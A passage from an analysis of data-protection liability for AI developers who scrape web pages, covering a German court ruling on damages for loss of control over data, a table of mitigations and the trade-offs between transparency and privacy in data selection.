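In November 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in a scraping case that loss of control over personal data is itself damage, even if nobody misused the data and the claimant felt no particular fear. Unknown people had used Facebook's contact search to match telephone numbers with profiles, and in 2021 they published data on about 533 million users. The court suggested that about €100 could be appropriate compensation for the loss of control alone.

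The ruling concerned the platform that failed to protect the data, so the closest parallel is a developer whose raw store leaks. If the 550 discarded pages with health details leaked and each author received €100, the developer would pay €55,000. Courts could award more for health data, but each author would have to prove that their page was in the store. Authors who had published the same details themselves would also find it harder to show that the leak made them lose control of them.

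Regulators have issued fines for failures of documentation, notice and legal basis, while damages depend more directly on exposure. The closest precedent for discarded data is still Hungary's fine against Digi, which forgot to delete a test database.

### Measures that reduce both kinds of risk

| Measure | Effect on compliance | Effect on theft of the raw store | Effect on inference from the model or selection |
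|---|---|---|---|
| Excluding addresses | Minimises data before collection | Leaves nothing to steal from those sites | Prevents traces, except through copies elsewhere |
| Filtering before storage | Supports minimisation and the EDPB's conditions for sensitive data | Protects whatever the filter catches | Little, if the filter compares pages with one another |
| Early deletion | Meets storage limitation | Strong once backups expire | None, because selection has already happened |
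| Access limits | Help to meet Article 32 | Strong while they hold | None |
| Withholding selection scores | Little, and may conflict with transparency | None | Stops the easiest attacks on guide sets |
| Privacy guarantee covering selection | Could support a claim that the model is anonymous | None | Strong if epsilon is small, but selection becomes less accurate |

A developer like the one in the example should start with the first four measures, because it has no private guide set and the documented leaks came from open databases and published files, while most of the selection attacks have only been shown in experiments. Excluding a site is the most reliable of the four because it does not depend on a filter's accuracy or on an administrator remembering to set a password.

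Access limits should cover backups and logs as well as the raw store. If backups had separate login details, an intruder who entered live storage on day 30 could not also take backup copies of the 350,000 pages the developer had just deleted. However, access limits do not extend the lawful storage period.

Withholding selection details conflicts with the EDPB's advice to publish the addresses of scraped pages in a searchable list. Anyone can use such a list to see which pages the developer collected, without an attack. But the people whose data is on those pages need the same information to exercise their rights.

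The developer can publish its table of sites and dates and answer questions about individual pages privately. It has no comparable reason to publish each page's score or why the page was rejected. Withholding these details would make it harder for outside researchers to check whether the filters treat some groups unfairly, so the developer should publish rejection rates for large categories. Keeping the scores secret is also a weak defence on its own, since an attacker who knows the scoring method can rerun it.

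Differential privacy uses almost the same comparison as the one between A(D) and A(D′) in the draft anonymisation guidelines. The deduplication attacks showed that a differential privacy guarantee covers rejected pages only if it is defined over the whole pool of collected pages, not just those used in training. A developer that cites differential privacy as evidence that its model is anonymous should therefore state which dataset the guarantee is defined over.
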